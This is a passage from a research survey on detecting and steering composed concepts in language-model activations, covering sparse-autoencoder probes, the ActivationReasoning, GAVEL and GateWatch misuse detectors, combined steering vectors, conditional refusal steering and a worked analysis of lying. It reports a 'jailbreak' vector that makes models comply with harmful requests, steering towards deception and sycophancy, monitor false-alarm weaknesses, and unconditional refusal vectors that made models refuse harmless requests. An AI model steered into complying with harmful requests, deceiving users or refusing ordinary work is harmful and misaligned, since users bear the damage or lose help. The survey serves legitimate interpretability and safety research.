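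Researchers can already trace how one feature inside a model strengthens or suppresses another. But such a connection doesn't show that the model represents what causes what in the story it is reading. The "hospital" feature might strengthen the "kind" feature because the two often occur together in text, and this would lead the model to judge the prison doctor too favorably. To judge him correctly, the model has to represent why he healed the prisoner.

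## Detecting composed concepts in a model's activations

A developer doesn't have to settle how people structure their concepts before building a detector and counting its mistakes. Three teams have done this with formulas over a model's activations. All three systems read the activations, turn them into parts that are present or absent, join the parts with logic and give a verdict, but their parts and formulas come from different places:

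| System | Parts | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| ActivationReasoning (October 2025) | SAE units | A decision tree learned from labelled text |
| GAVEL (January 2026) | 23 trained detectors | Nine rules written by hand |
| GateWatch (November 2026) | SAE units | Small logic circuits found by a program |

### The plain probe as a yardstick

A developer who only wants accuracy can skip the formula and train one probe on examples of the whole concept. People can't see why such a probe gives a particular output, so a formula may be worth using even if it makes somewhat more mistakes. Some of those mistakes come from using SAE units, whatever formula combines them.

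In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they trained five ordinary kinds of probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They trained the SAE probes on up to 128 SAE units, choosing those whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

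They used one set of data to pick the best probe for each task and another to test it, as a developer would. An SAE probe was picked for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes among the options made the average test result slightly worse. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage when examples were few, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

The same researchers show that a weak baseline can make a method look good. When both SAE probes and ordinary probes read only the last token of a text, SAE probes won 2.2% of the time. Letting the SAE probes use the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could use the whole text too.

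SAE probes also did worse on texts unlike their training examples. One SAE unit detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was 0.64 on French translations because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for harmful intent in users' prompts. On unfamiliar kinds of prompt, SAE probes did worse than linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. Newer SAE designs may not solve the problem. They reconstruct activations better, but they did not produce significantly better probes. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that how well an SAE reconstructs activations may be a poor guide to how useful it is.

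One result does favour SAE units. In a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a vote among three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, a single SAE unit matched the vote much more often than an ordinary probe did. The probe was trained on the faulty labels, which were not used to train the SAE. SAE units could therefore help detect harassment, where labels are also noisy.

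### From one unit to a tree of conditions

Helff and colleagues tested ActivationReasoning on BeaverTails, a collection of questions and chatbot answers with labels for 14 kinds of harm. They ran each text through Llama 3.1 8B and an SAE with about 262,000 units, averaged the scores over the tokens and applied a cut-off. They used about 3,700 examples to choose units and 3,000 to test them.

| Method | Average balanced accuracy |
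|---|---|
| The unit most active on examples of the harm | 57.9% |
| The unit that best separates examples from non-examples, with a fitted cut-off | 73.4% |
| A weighted sum of five units | 79.2% |
| A decision tree | 83.0% |

The decision tree tests whether one unit is above a cut-off, then uses the result to choose the next test, up to five in a row. Each path that ends in "yes" is an AND of the conditions along it, some of them negated, and the whole tree is an OR of these paths. The tree can therefore express a rule such as "slur AND NOT educational", which is close to the harassment formula.

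The largest improvement, 15.5 points, came from choosing a better unit and cut-off, with no logic involved. Adding more units gave another 5.8 points, and the tree gave 3.8. Even the tree's gain may not come from logic, because a tree with five levels can use up to 31 different units, while the weighted sum used only five. The hand-written rules did very little in this test, since they only classed each kind of harm as unsafe, which is a single OR.

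The terrorism results are the best evidence for combining units. The best single unit scored 52.2%, no better than the baseline. Five units reached 72.4% and the tree reached 86.0%, so the model had usable information about terrorism even though no single unit captured it. Combining units helped less with broad moral categories. The best score for "non-violent unethical behaviour" was 66.3%, and misinformation was even harder to detect.

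The published scores for single categories need some caution because some don't match the stated gains. For hate, the tree scores 70.7% against a baseline of 52.9%, a difference of 17.8 points, but the stated gain is 23.7 points. Other categories have smaller mismatches. The 14 scores do average 83.0%, and the tree's 13.6-point lead on terrorism is more than twice the largest mismatch, but small differences between categories mean little.

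A detector with a balanced accuracy of 83% can also raise far too many false alarms in use if harmful messages are rare. Suppose it finds 83% of harmful messages and correctly passes 83% of harmless ones, and one message in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 messages, it will find 83 of the 100 harmful ones and raise 16,983 false alarms. To reduce the false alarms, a developer would have to set the cut-off much higher, and the detector would then miss more harmful messages.

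The researchers also tested the system on logic puzzles about invented creatures, supplying the rules directly to a logic program. With Llama, accuracy stayed about the same whether the puzzles needed one step (95.0%), three (95.6%) or five (95.3%). The number of SAE units per concept affected accuracy much more. With Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on the one-step puzzles was 59% with five units per concept, 94% with seven and 82% with eleven.

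Another test replaced colour words with comparisons, so that a red train carriage was "painted like a tomato". Single SAE units in Llama had recognised 95% of plainly named colours but recognised none of the comparisons. With several units per colour and adjusted cut-offs, the system recognised 93% of the comparisons, but it recognised "like a banana" as yellow 81% of the time in Llama and 12% in Gemma. Threats can be just as indirect, so a developer who tests a "threat" part only on plain threats won't find such gaps.

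### Hand-written rules over trained parts

For GAVEL, Rozenfeld and colleagues first chose 23 parts, including "threaten", "build trust" and "payment tools", and then trained a detector for them. They didn't rely on SAEs because an SAE may never find the concepts that a policy needs.

For each part, GPT-4.1 wrote several hundred short example texts. The researchers then told the monitored model to revise each text while thinking about that part, such as making threats, and recorded its activations as it wrote. A small network learned to recognise the parts from these activations, five tokens at a time. Each training example illustrated only one part, but the network could recognise several at once in real use.

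Three of the nine rules are

tax scam = threat AND taxation

racist content = creating content AND ethnic or racial identity AND (threat OR hate speech)

election propaganda = creating content AND electoral politics

The rule for election propaganda can give a false positive even if each of its parts is accurate. For example, a student who asks for a neutral summary of two parties' tax plans meets both conditions but isn't asking for propaganda.

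GAVEL can also give a rule a score instead of a yes or no. For a rule that joins k parts with AND, with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the score is their geometric mean:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

This is less strict than a separate cut-off for each part. The two vicious messages that scored 0.9 for hostility and 0.4 for persistence get a combined score of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, so a cut-off of 0.5 would catch them. But unlike an ordinary average, the combined score is zero if any part is certainly absent, however high the other parts score.

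On Mistral 7B, GAVEL's nine rules had a mean AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.97 for a classifier trained to recognise the nine misuses directly. For each misuse, the test included 500 harmless conversations on closely related topics, such as questions about the history of an ethnic group. GAVEL flagged almost none of them, and the direct classifier flagged 7%.

The direct classifier's 7% average would fall to 3.5% without phishing, where it flagged 35% of the harmless conversations. It had also trained only on harmful conversations. Another detector in the comparison, which ran on a different model, had trained on 9,000 harmless conversations as well. It flagged no everyday conversations but 70% of the closely related ones. Harmless examples probably help most when they resemble the cases the detector has to tell apart, and a direct classifier trained on such examples would have been a stronger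 baseline.

The test conversations may have been too easy, because GPT-4.1 wrote them to a specification and real scammers and racists don't write that way. GPT-4.1 also wrote the texts used to train the parts, and GPT-5 checked the test conversations.

### False alarms in everyday conversations

GAVEL lost this advantage on two existing sets of everyday conversations. It wrongly flagged 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat and 0.8% from DialogSum, while the direct classifier wrongly flagged 3% and 0%. A chatbot company that applied GAVEL's rules to traffic like UltraChat would interrupt about one in eleven harmless conversations.

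GAVEL counts a part as present if it has appeared anywhere in the conversation, and this may explain some of the false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly reports a threat in one of every 1,000 five-token pieces, and a conversation has 200 pieces. If the errors are independent, it will report a threat in

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

of harmless conversations. Joining two such parts with AND reduces false alarms to 3.3%, but joining eight with OR raises them to 80%. GAVEL's rule for romance scams contains an OR of eight parts, which only its other conditions keep in check.

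None of the nine rules uses NOT. With only AND and OR, a rule that has become true in such a window can't become false again, so longer conversations provide more chances for a false alarm. The lack of NOT also means the experiment didn't test exception clauses such as "unless quoted for teaching", although GAVEL allows them.

The researchers also had an automatic tool write parts and rules for conversations from other collections. The resulting detectors flagged 76% of phishing cases, 97% of political ones, 91% of racist texts and 98% of homophobic ones. These figures are hard to judge without the matching false-positive rates, because a detector that flags everything would score 100%.

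The trained parts carried over well to other languages, unlike the "living room" unit, which didn't respond to French. The researchers trained them on English texts, then tested four of the misuses in Spanish and Mandarin. The parts detected between 86% and 98% of cases, with at most 2% false alarms.

### Circuits with at most five gates

Spanioli and David designed GateWatch to run many readable detectors at once. They started with SAE units from all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. For each unit, they recorded whether it was active at the last token, at least once in the text, and at least twice, which gives about two million possible inputs.

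A program keeps the inputs whose rates of occurrence differ most between positive and negative examples. It can then build circuits from them by searching for formulas, by training a network of adjustable gates, or by turning a weighted sum into logic and removing the least useful gates. Each gate joins two inputs with an operator such as AND, OR or XOR, and NOT doesn't count towards the gate limit. For most tasks, the program had 924 examples for building circuits and 100 for choosing among them.

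The researchers tested the circuits on 24 of the tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. The search method produced all the circuits below except the large one, which is an exact conversion of a weighted sum.

| Detector | What it reads | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary probe for each task | Layer 20, last token | 83.84% |
| Probe on all 16,384 SAE units | Layer 20, last token | 81.66% |
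| Weighted sum of at most 256 yes-or-no units | Layer 20, last token | 79.17% |
| The same sum as a circuit, with 6,157 gates on average | Layer 20, last token | 79.17% |
| Circuit with at most five gates | Layer 20, last token | 74.02% |
| Circuit with at most five gates | All layers, last token | 78.54% |
| Circuit with at most five gates | All layers, all tokens | 80.49% |

The best small circuits used an average of 3.8 SAE units and came within 1.17 points of the full SAE probe, a difference that is not statistically significant over 24 tasks. But the circuits had access to the whole text at every layer, while the probe had access to a single token at a single layer. With equal access, the circuits were 7.64 points behind. Much of their apparent strength therefore came from this wider access, as it did for the SAE probes that used the whole text.

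Converting the weighted sum into logic gates changed none of its answers but made the formula far too long to read. Pruning it to five gates made it readable but lowered the average accuracy to 70.95%, a loss of about eight points. The five-gate circuits found by search did better but were still about five points below the weighted sum. Allowing ten gates instead of five gained only 0.28 points when the circuits could use every available input, so most of the loss probably came from using fewer features.

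Another experiment supports this. The researchers gave each small circuit's inputs to four other kinds of classifier, including a weighted sum and a small neural network. These scored between 80.39% and 80.61%, compared with 80.49% for the circuits. The similar scores are not very surprising, because four yes-or-no inputs have only 16 combinations, and almost any method can learn the most common label for each. The experiment shows that five gates were enough for these inputs, but not that logic circuits would match other methods on a hundred inputs.

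The circuits did at least as well as the full SAE probe on ten tasks, but not all ten are convincing. In the test for AI-written text, 98.8% of the examples have the same label, so a detector that always gave that label would match the circuit's 98.84%. On toxicity, the task closest to harassment, the circuit scored 88.89% and the probe 84.85%, a difference of four texts out of 99.

Composed detectors are probably fast enough for practical use. A model with 1,000 GateWatch circuits attached produced text at 97–98% of its normal rate, and GAVEL added less than 1% to the time per token.

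### Rules that are readable but hard to understand

A reader can see the whole rule in a small circuit, but the rule may make little sense. GateWatch's circuit for grammatical sentences was right 80.00% of the time, slightly better than the ordinary probe. It has three inputs, and the labels for two of them mention financial results and legal terms, which have no obvious connection with grammar.

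The labels may be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a unit that picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic label described the names of researchers and scientific authors. A unit can also be useful for the wrong reason. One unit that mostly responded to full stops and other punctuation distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts in that collection were more likely to end with a full stop.

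A reader who sees "full stop" in a rule for AI-written text will at least become suspicious. An ordinary probe had learned the same shortcut, and the researchers could also find it there by looking for the tokens that activated the probe most strongly. Spanioli and David acknowledge that it is still unknown whether people understand small circuits better than a list of a probe's largest weights.

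These circuits also differ from the composed concepts Wentworth had in mind. The program made financial results an input to "grammatical" because they happened to separate the examples, and it would choose different inputs for another collection. GAVEL comes closer to the proposal because people chose each part and rule for its meaning. A trained part can still learn something other than the concept it is named after, so a developer has to check it on new examples.

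### Measured collisions

Spanioli and David counted collisions, in which texts with opposite labels have the same feature values, for the task of recognising sadness in tweets. They used only units active at the last token:

| Features | Tweets that share a combination with a tweet of the opposite label | Test tweets whose combination had appeared before |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.08% | not reported |
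| 16 | 51.70% | 53.63% |
| 32 | 7.68% | 13.29% |
| 64 | 1.64% | 8.07% |
| 128 | 0.20% | 6.78% |

Even with a collision rate of 95%, a rule can be right more than 5% of the time by giving each combination its more common label. In the main experiment, the five-gate circuit for sadness scored 68.14%, better than the ordinary probe's 63.21%.

With 128 features, a rule that only stored the verdict for each combination would leave more than 93% of the test tweets without a verdict. A developer therefore needs features that separate the important cases without giving every text its own combination, and eight well-chosen features could be better than 128 poor ones.

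### Which part limits accuracy

In these experiments, the features limited accuracy much more than the logic did. Extra reasoning steps did not reduce accuracy on ActivationReasoning's puzzles, and other classifiers given the same inputs did no better than GateWatch's circuits. Changing the features had large effects. For example, Rozenfeld and colleagues compared two kinds of activations from the same layers as input for GAVEL's part detectors. The system found 31% of the racist conversations with one kind and all of them with the other.

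GateWatch's task about morally valid excuses suggests that the problem is both the choice of features and the lack of good ones, though the two are hard to separate. The best ordinary probe scored 87.07%, so the activations contained much relevant information. The probe on all 16,384 SAE units scored 80.70%, which suggests that some of this information was lost or spread across too many units. The five-gate circuit scored 72.18%, even though it could read every layer and token. It scored 60.63% when limited to the same layer and token as the probes.

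GateWatch ranks its input features one at a time, so a better selection method might recover part of the difference between 72% and 81%. But better selection is unlikely to help much if no existing feature represents how an excuse relates to a duty. A developer would then have to train a new component, as in GAVEL, or use an ordinary probe for the whole judgement.

These experiments were a less demanding test of the logic than of the features, and none of them tested a hand-written exception to a value concept. ActivationReasoning's rules for harm had one condition each, GAVEL's rules had no exceptions, and GateWatch's program could use NOT wherever it improved the score, whether or not the exception made moral sense.

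A fairer test of the harassment formula would have people label 1,000 messages for harassment and separately for each part of the formula, such as "threat" and "quoted for teaching". Applying the formula to their labels for the parts would show how often the definition itself is wrong, and applying it to the model's features would show how much the features add to the errors. If accuracy were 90% with people's labels and 75% with the model's features, the developer should work on the features. If it were already 75% with people's labels, better features would probably not help, and the formula would need new clauses, new parts or a different kind of rule.

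## Steering a model towards several concepts at once

The detectors in the last section only read a model's activations. Steering changes them. A developer who wants answers that are both concise and expert can add two steering vectors to the activation h:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

Adding a "concise" steering vector to an "expert" one pushes the model along both directions at every token, even if the answer is already short or the user wanted a joke instead of an expert opinion. The sum is therefore not a logical AND, which would test whether both conditions hold in the case at hand. Adding the same vector twice also doubles the push, whereas "A AND A" means the same as "A".

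The word "and" can join conditions, as in "refuse if the message is hostile and persistent", or goals, as in "be honest and kind". Adding two steering vectors is at best a way to pursue two goals, and how well it works depends partly on the angle between the vectors.

### Directions that cancel or amplify

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured this cosine for vectors that steer Llama 3.2 3B towards different tones. At layer 14, it was −0.45 between the concise and expert vectors and 0.46 between the casual and empathetic ones.

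If we draw the concise vector in two dimensions as (1, 0), an expert vector of the same length is (−0.45, 0.89), and their sum is (0.55, 0.89). The expert vector cancels part of the push along the concise direction, reducing it from 1 to 0.55, and the concise vector reduces the push along the expert direction by the same amount. The casual and empathetic vectors instead reinforce each other, so the push along each of their directions rises to 1.46.

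| Pair | Cosine | Push along each direction | Strength needed for a push of 1 | Total movement at that strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and expert | −0.45 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| Two orthogonal vectors | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Casual and empathetic | 0.46 | 1.46 | 0.68 | 1.17 |

A developer can offset the cancellation by raising both strengths, but this moves the activation further, and large movements tend to make the text incoherent. Adding more vectors can make the cancellation worse. If three vectors all had cosines of −0.45 with each other, the net push along each would be only 1 − 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.1.

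Vectors also differ in length. In Ghasemi and colleagues' study of personality traits, the longest vector at one layer was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If the expert vector were 2.8 times as long as the concise one, the push along the concise direction would be 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26, and the sum would steer the model away from being concise. Scaling all the vectors to the same length avoids this, but the developer still has to choose a strength for each.

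### Merged vectors and a trained "and"

In an early test reported in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) tried to steer Llama 2 7B Chat towards five behaviours, including wealth-seeking, agreeableness and myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later). They merged the five behaviours' steering vectors into one by summing or averaging them, with and without tuning each vector's strength separately. Only myopia moved substantially in the intended direction.

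They had more success when they added each vector at a different layer, from 11 to 15. Myopia and wealth-seeking then responded about as well as when steered alone. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded weakly and unreliably. The fifth behaviour, agreeing with the user's politics, had barely responded even when steered alone.

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, replaced addition with a learned method. They used 15 behaviours that a program can check, such as answering in Spanish, using 10 to 50 words or writing everything in capitals. Each behaviour had its own steering token, a vector placed after the prompt in the model's input as if it were a word. They trained the token until the model responded to it much as it would to a written instruction such as "Answer in Spanish".

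They then froze these tokens and trained an "and" token that goes between two of them, using pairs drawn from 11 of the behaviours. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on combinations that include at least one of the other four, so the "and" token had to work with behaviours it had not been trained on.

| Method | Pairs: both satisfied | Triples: all satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Summed steering vectors | 0.5% | 0.1% |
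| Steering tokens in a row | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Steering tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 66.4% | 47.1% |
| Written instructions | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Steering tokens joined by the trained "and" | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Trained "and" plus written instructions | 76.3% | 62.9% |

The summed vectors failed almost completely, but this doesn't show how much of the failure came from adding them. Radevski and colleagues used the same layer and strength for every behaviour. They also note that in earlier work, vectors of this kind did much worse than written instructions on such checkable behaviours, even when applied one at a time.

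The trained "and" is more impressive, since it scored about five points higher than the written instructions for both pairs and triples, but it scored lower in some cases. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 67.0% on pairs, compared with 67.8% for the instructions. On a larger Qwen model asked to satisfy four requirements at once, it scored 53.5%, compared with 64.4% for the instructions.

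It also isn't a logical operator, because the order of the tokens matters. For triples on Qwen3-8B, accuracy differed by more than 20 points on average between the best and worst orders. The token seems to mean something like "follow both of these instructions". That is useful for joining goals, but a developer can't use it to check whether two conditions hold.

The behaviours were also unusually easy to combine and score. An answer can be in Spanish and under 50 words without any compromise, and a program can confirm both. Honesty and kindness sometimes conflict, and a simple program can't check whether an answer achieved both.

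### Choosing a layer and a strength for each vector

Plain addition can work much better than 0.5%. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of vector on four models with between 8 and 70 billion parameters. One changed the language of the answer, one shortened it, and one, a "jailbreak" vector, made the model comply with harmful requests. The researchers scaled every vector to length 1, then tested each one alone to choose its layer and strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the other two at layer 14.

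Each combination was scored with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one goal fails, and the relevance of the answer also counted. The language and jailbreak vectors together beat written instructions on average in all four models. The language and conciseness vectors together generally did worse than instructions, and the results varied more across languages. Combining all three vectors also beat instructions.

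The last result seems odd, since the trio includes the pair that did worse. A likely explanation is that instructions work poorly for jailbreaking. The models often refused harmful requests even when told not to, and a refusal counts as a failure. Language and conciseness make a fairer comparison, and instructions usually worked better than steering on those.

Kang and colleagues conjecture that adding steering vectors works when the vectors are nearly orthogonal. The cosines between their three kinds of vector were mostly close to zero. The language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly at later layers, which might explain that pair's weaker results. But the researchers added the vectors at earlier layers, where they overlapped less, so this explanation is uncertain.

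Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, provide evidence against relying on tuning or orthogonality. They studied 36 writing preferences, such as rhyme, sarcasm, emojis and a formal tone, on two models with seven and eight billion parameters. They tuned a layer and a strength for each preference, then combined the vectors in several ways. A judge model scored how strongly each preference showed and how coherent the text was, both out of 100.

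Steering with two vectors at once weakened the preferences under every method, by 15.7 to 40.1 points compared with steering for one preference at a time. Adding each vector at its own layer and strength, much as Kang and colleagues did, weakened them by 26.6 points on Qwen and 18.9 on Llama. Coherence fell to 40.5 and 47.7, well below the researchers' minimum of 75.

They also tried making the vectors orthogonal when both had the same best layer. This means removing from the second vector whatever lies along the first:

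v₂′ = v₂ − (v₂·v₁)v₁, where v₁ has length 1

It did no better overall, with losses of 28.5 and 15.7 points. The two-dimensional example suggests one reason, which is that making opposed vectors orthogonal protects one goal but weakens the other. Removing the concise part of the expert vector leaves (0, 0.89), so the new sum is (1, 0.89). The concise direction now gets its full push of 1, but the push along the original expert direction falls from 0.55 to 0.35.

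The two studies' results may differ because choosing a language and overriding a refusal are fairly separate changes, whereas two writing styles interfere with each other in the same sentences. Subbiah and colleagues had also chosen each vector's strength to express its preference as much as possible while keeping the text coherent, so using two vectors at full strength probably made the text less coherent than they allowed. Averaging vectors of equal length kept the text more coherent but still weakened the preferences. On Qwen, one version scored 97.0 for coherence, but its score for expressing the preferences fell by 40.1 points.

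Even on its own, a steering vector may not work on tasks other than the one it was tuned on. Subbiah and colleagues tuned their vectors on short questions, then used them for writing emails and summaries. For many preferences, the effect was much weaker, especially in summaries. Someone who tunes an "honest" vector on trivia questions and wants to use it for medical advice should therefore test it there before combining it with other vectors.

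### A direction for the combination itself

A developer could collect examples of the combination and extract a new vector from them, instead of adding two existing vectors. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for personality in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*. They used eight styles of thinking from Carl Jung's theory, such as exploring possibilities and checking logical consistency. These styles are not as well validated as other personality measures, but they provide scores that researchers can combine.

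The researchers had language models play more than 2,100 fictional characters and answer a personality questionnaire for each. For a joint target, they ranked the characters by the sum of two scores and subtracted the average activation for the bottom ten from the average for the top ten. They then looked for the weights that best rebuilt this joint vector u₁₂ from the two single vectors:

u₁₂ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + r

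The length of the remainder r measures how much of the joint vector the single vectors miss. If the joint vector has length 1, a remainder of 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no match. Over twelve joint targets, the average remainder was 0.38 on Llama, 0.35 on Qwen and 0.19 on Gemma. For unrelated pairs of styles, it was 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38, respectively.

Even with a remainder of 0.38, the joint vector and the best combination have a cosine of about 0.92, though Zai and colleagues call the remainders substantial. The weights may matter more, since the best ones for logic and possibilities on Llama were 0.93 and 0.25, far from an equal sum. The researchers did not test whether the remainder changes the model's behaviour, and they measured steering only through the model's questionnaire answers.

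The joint target isn't an AND either, because a character with scores of 100 and 40 ranks the same as one with 70 and 70. Ranking characters by the lower of their two scores would come closer, but the resulting vector still wouldn't act like an AND. Suppose two features are orthogonal and all four combinations are equally common. Texts with both features average (1, 1), and the other texts average (1/3, 1/3). The difference between these averages is (2/3, 2/3), which has the same direction as the sum of the two single vectors.

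A detector can use this direction to compute an AND if its cut-off is high enough. A steering vector has no cut-off, so the difference between "both" and "either" disappears. To preserve that difference, the developer has to use a detector to control when the vector is applied.

### Detect first, then steer

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, showed how to do this. They used one vector to recognise a kind of prompt and another to change the response:

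h′ = h + f(h)αv

Here f(h) is 1 if the activation passes a threshold for the condition and 0 otherwise. When f(h) is 0, the model runs unchanged. With a "harmful" condition and a refusal vector, the open model Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of harmful prompts, up from 19.3%. Its refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. Adding the refusal vector without a condition made models refuse harmless requests as well.

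The researchers also combined conditions. One rule, "if the prompt is hate speech or asks for a legal opinion, refuse", is an OR of two thresholds. Another made a model answer only health questions by reversing the comparison, so that it refused whenever the condition for health questions wasn't met. This kind of rule also worked on topics not used in training, such as gambling and malware, because the model refused any prompt that didn't meet the condition for the permitted topic. These rules worked better when the permitted topic was more distinct from the others.

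Their main examples don't include an AND, but adding one would only require f to check that both thresholds are passed. In principle, f could be a whole composed concept. If a developer used the harassment formula as the condition and refusal as the response, the model would refuse to write a threat to a neighbour but would still help with the moderators' handbook. The "unless" belongs in the detector because no choice of v can express it.

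When a detector controls steering, a false alarm changes the model's answer, whereas a false alarm from a monitor may only send a conversation to a reviewer. Once the condition holds, Lee and colleagues' method also keeps adding the vector for the rest of the response, even if an exception becomes clear halfway through. Rules can also interfere with each other. When the researchers removed refusals for some topics and added them for others, the added refusals became less reliable.

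Ghasemi and colleagues put a simpler check inside the steering method itself. If s is the activation's score along a wanted direction, their method corrects that direction in proportion to

g = max(0, −s)

The method corrects a token's activation for conciseness only if it points away from "concise", and the correction grows with the distance. It also rotates the relevant part of the activation instead of adding to it, and the rotation itself doesn't change the activation's length. Checking whether a trait is already present avoids some unnecessary steering, but the method doesn't check whether the trait is appropriate, so it would still steer towards an expert tone when someone had asked for a joke.

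### Subtracting a vector is not NOT

"NOT hostile" is true of a friendly letter, a recipe and a blank page. Subtracting a "hostile" vector pushes the model towards whatever lies in the opposite direction, which could be warmth or flattery, rather than selecting all texts that aren't hostile. Lee and colleagues' method separates logical negation from vector subtraction. Reversing the comparison in the steering condition changes which prompts trigger steering, while reversing the sign of the refusal vector makes the model less likely to refuse.

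Reversing a concept's vector may not produce the vector for the opposite concept. Ghasemi and colleagues extracted separate vectors for honesty and dishonesty and found a cosine of about −0.52 between them, whereas exact opposites would have a cosine of −1. Subtracting an honesty vector of length 1 therefore moves the activation 0.52 towards dishonesty and 0.85 at right angles to it. Likewise, subtracting "dishonest" may not have the same effect as adding "honest", and might make the model vague instead.

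Combinations cause a further problem. "NOT (hostile AND persistent)" is true if either trait is missing, so it allows a friendly reminder sent for the third time. Subtracting both vectors gives

−(v₁ + v₂) = −v₁ − v₂

which pushes away from hostility and from persistence. This is closer to "NOT hostile AND NOT persistent", and it could stop the model from writing the reminder.

Subtracting a vector can also strengthen the behaviour it was meant to reduce. When van der Weij and colleagues subtracted one of their merged vectors, the model became more myopic than it was without steering.

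A closer match to "absent" is to remove the direction altogether:

h′ = h − (h·v)v, where v has length 1

If an activation scores 3 for hostility, subtracting 5v takes the score to −2, while this operation takes it to 0. Like subtraction, though, it applies to every text without testing any condition, so it would remove hostility from a villain's speech in a play unless a detector switched it off.

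### Tests on values

Most of these experiments combined languages, formats or styles. Ghasemi and colleagues came closest to testing values, because their traits included deception, evil, empathy and sycophancy, along with humour. On Llama 3.2 3B, a judge model gave unsteered answers an average of 1.76 out of 10 for pairs of these traits. Adding vectors raised the average to 2.50, and the rotation method raised it to 4.03 with a small loss of coherence. For sets of three traits, the scores were 1.92 without steering, 2.33 with added vectors and 3.75 with rotation.

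Steering can shift several value-laden traits at once, but the effects were moderate, and making a model more deceptive is a different task from making it more honest. The researchers did raise one attribute while lowering another, but in their example they made the tone more casual and less expert. They leave a systematic study of suppressing several undesirable traits to future work.

An average score can also rise when an AND fails, because some targets can improve while others don't. On sets of three tones, addition raised the average on all three models that Ghasemi and colleagues tested. But their measure of balanced improvement, which is negative whenever at least one target fails to improve, was slightly below zero on each model. Someone who wants honest and kind answers should therefore count how many answers are both, as Radevski and colleagues did for their simpler behaviours.

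None of these studies steered towards fairness or consent, or tested a rule such as "be honest unless the user asks for fiction". Feedback on bad poems would make a good first test. An honest and kind reply has to mention the poem's faults without humiliating its author, so the two goals are in tension but can both be met. Researchers could compare summed vectors, a single vector extracted from good replies, and a written instruction, with people judging honesty and kindness separately. They should also include requests for an insulting comic review, to see whether a detector can turn off the steering towards kindness when the user doesn't want it.

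## A worked case: building the concept of lying

Lying is a good value concept to build from start to finish because linguists have already divided it into parts and asked people about every combination of them. In *Prototype Semantics* (1981), Linda Coleman and Paul Kay proposed that a typical lie has three elements:

- F: the statement is false
- B: the speaker believes that it is false
- D: the speaker intends to deceive the listener

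### Eight stories

Coleman and Kay wrote a story for each of the eight combinations and showed the stories to 71 native English speakers at a university in California. For each story, people chose "a lie", "not a lie" or "I can't say", then stated how sure they were that most others would agree. The two answers gave a score from 1 (very sure that it wasn't a lie) to 7 (very sure that it was), with "I can't say" as 4. In a dissertation, the linguist Adha reports the average scores from the 67 people whose answers Coleman and Kay used.

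| Story | F | B | D | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moe has eaten the cake and says he hasn't | yes | yes | yes | 6.96 |
| Katerina says she is ill to avoid a test, and turns out to have measles | no | yes | yes | 5.16 |
| After a dismal dinner, a guest politely tells his boss's wife it was terrific | yes | yes | no | 4.70 |
| A sports fan with a ticket for the match calls in sick, and turns out to have food poisoning | no | yes | no | 4.61 |
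| A boy going to play pool tells his mother he is "going by the candy store", not knowing that it has moved | yes | no | yes | 3.66 |
| Mary's boyfriend asks if she has seen her ex. She says, truthfully, that he has been ill, but she had a date with him last night | no | no | yes | 3.48 |
| A nurse mixes up two charts and names the wrong operation | yes | no | no | 2.97 |
| John says, truthfully, that someone else stepped on the golf ball | no | no | no | 1.06 |

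In each of 19 pairs of stories, one story had all the elements of the other and at least one more, and most people gave that story the higher score. Coleman and Kay then compared stories that differed in exactly two elements and found that B mattered most, D next and F least. They concluded that "lie" has a prototype instead of a list of necessary conditions.

Even the labels for the elements are open to dispute. Coleman and Kay marked the sports fan as not intending to deceive, but a respondent in a later Hungarian version wrote that the fan's intention to skip work led him to lie. A model's feature for intention could differ from Coleman and Kay's label for the same reason.

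### Three rules for a lie

Coleman and Kay didn't turn their results into a detector. The rules and weights below are new constructions, worked out from their averages as an illustration, and nobody has tested them on a language model. The strict rule requires all three elements:

F AND B AND D

For the weighted rule, each element's weight is the average score of the four stories that have it minus the average of the four that don't. For B, this is 5.36 − 2.79 = 2.57. With a constant added to match the overall average, the rule is

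score = 1.56 + 1.00F + 2.57B + 1.48D

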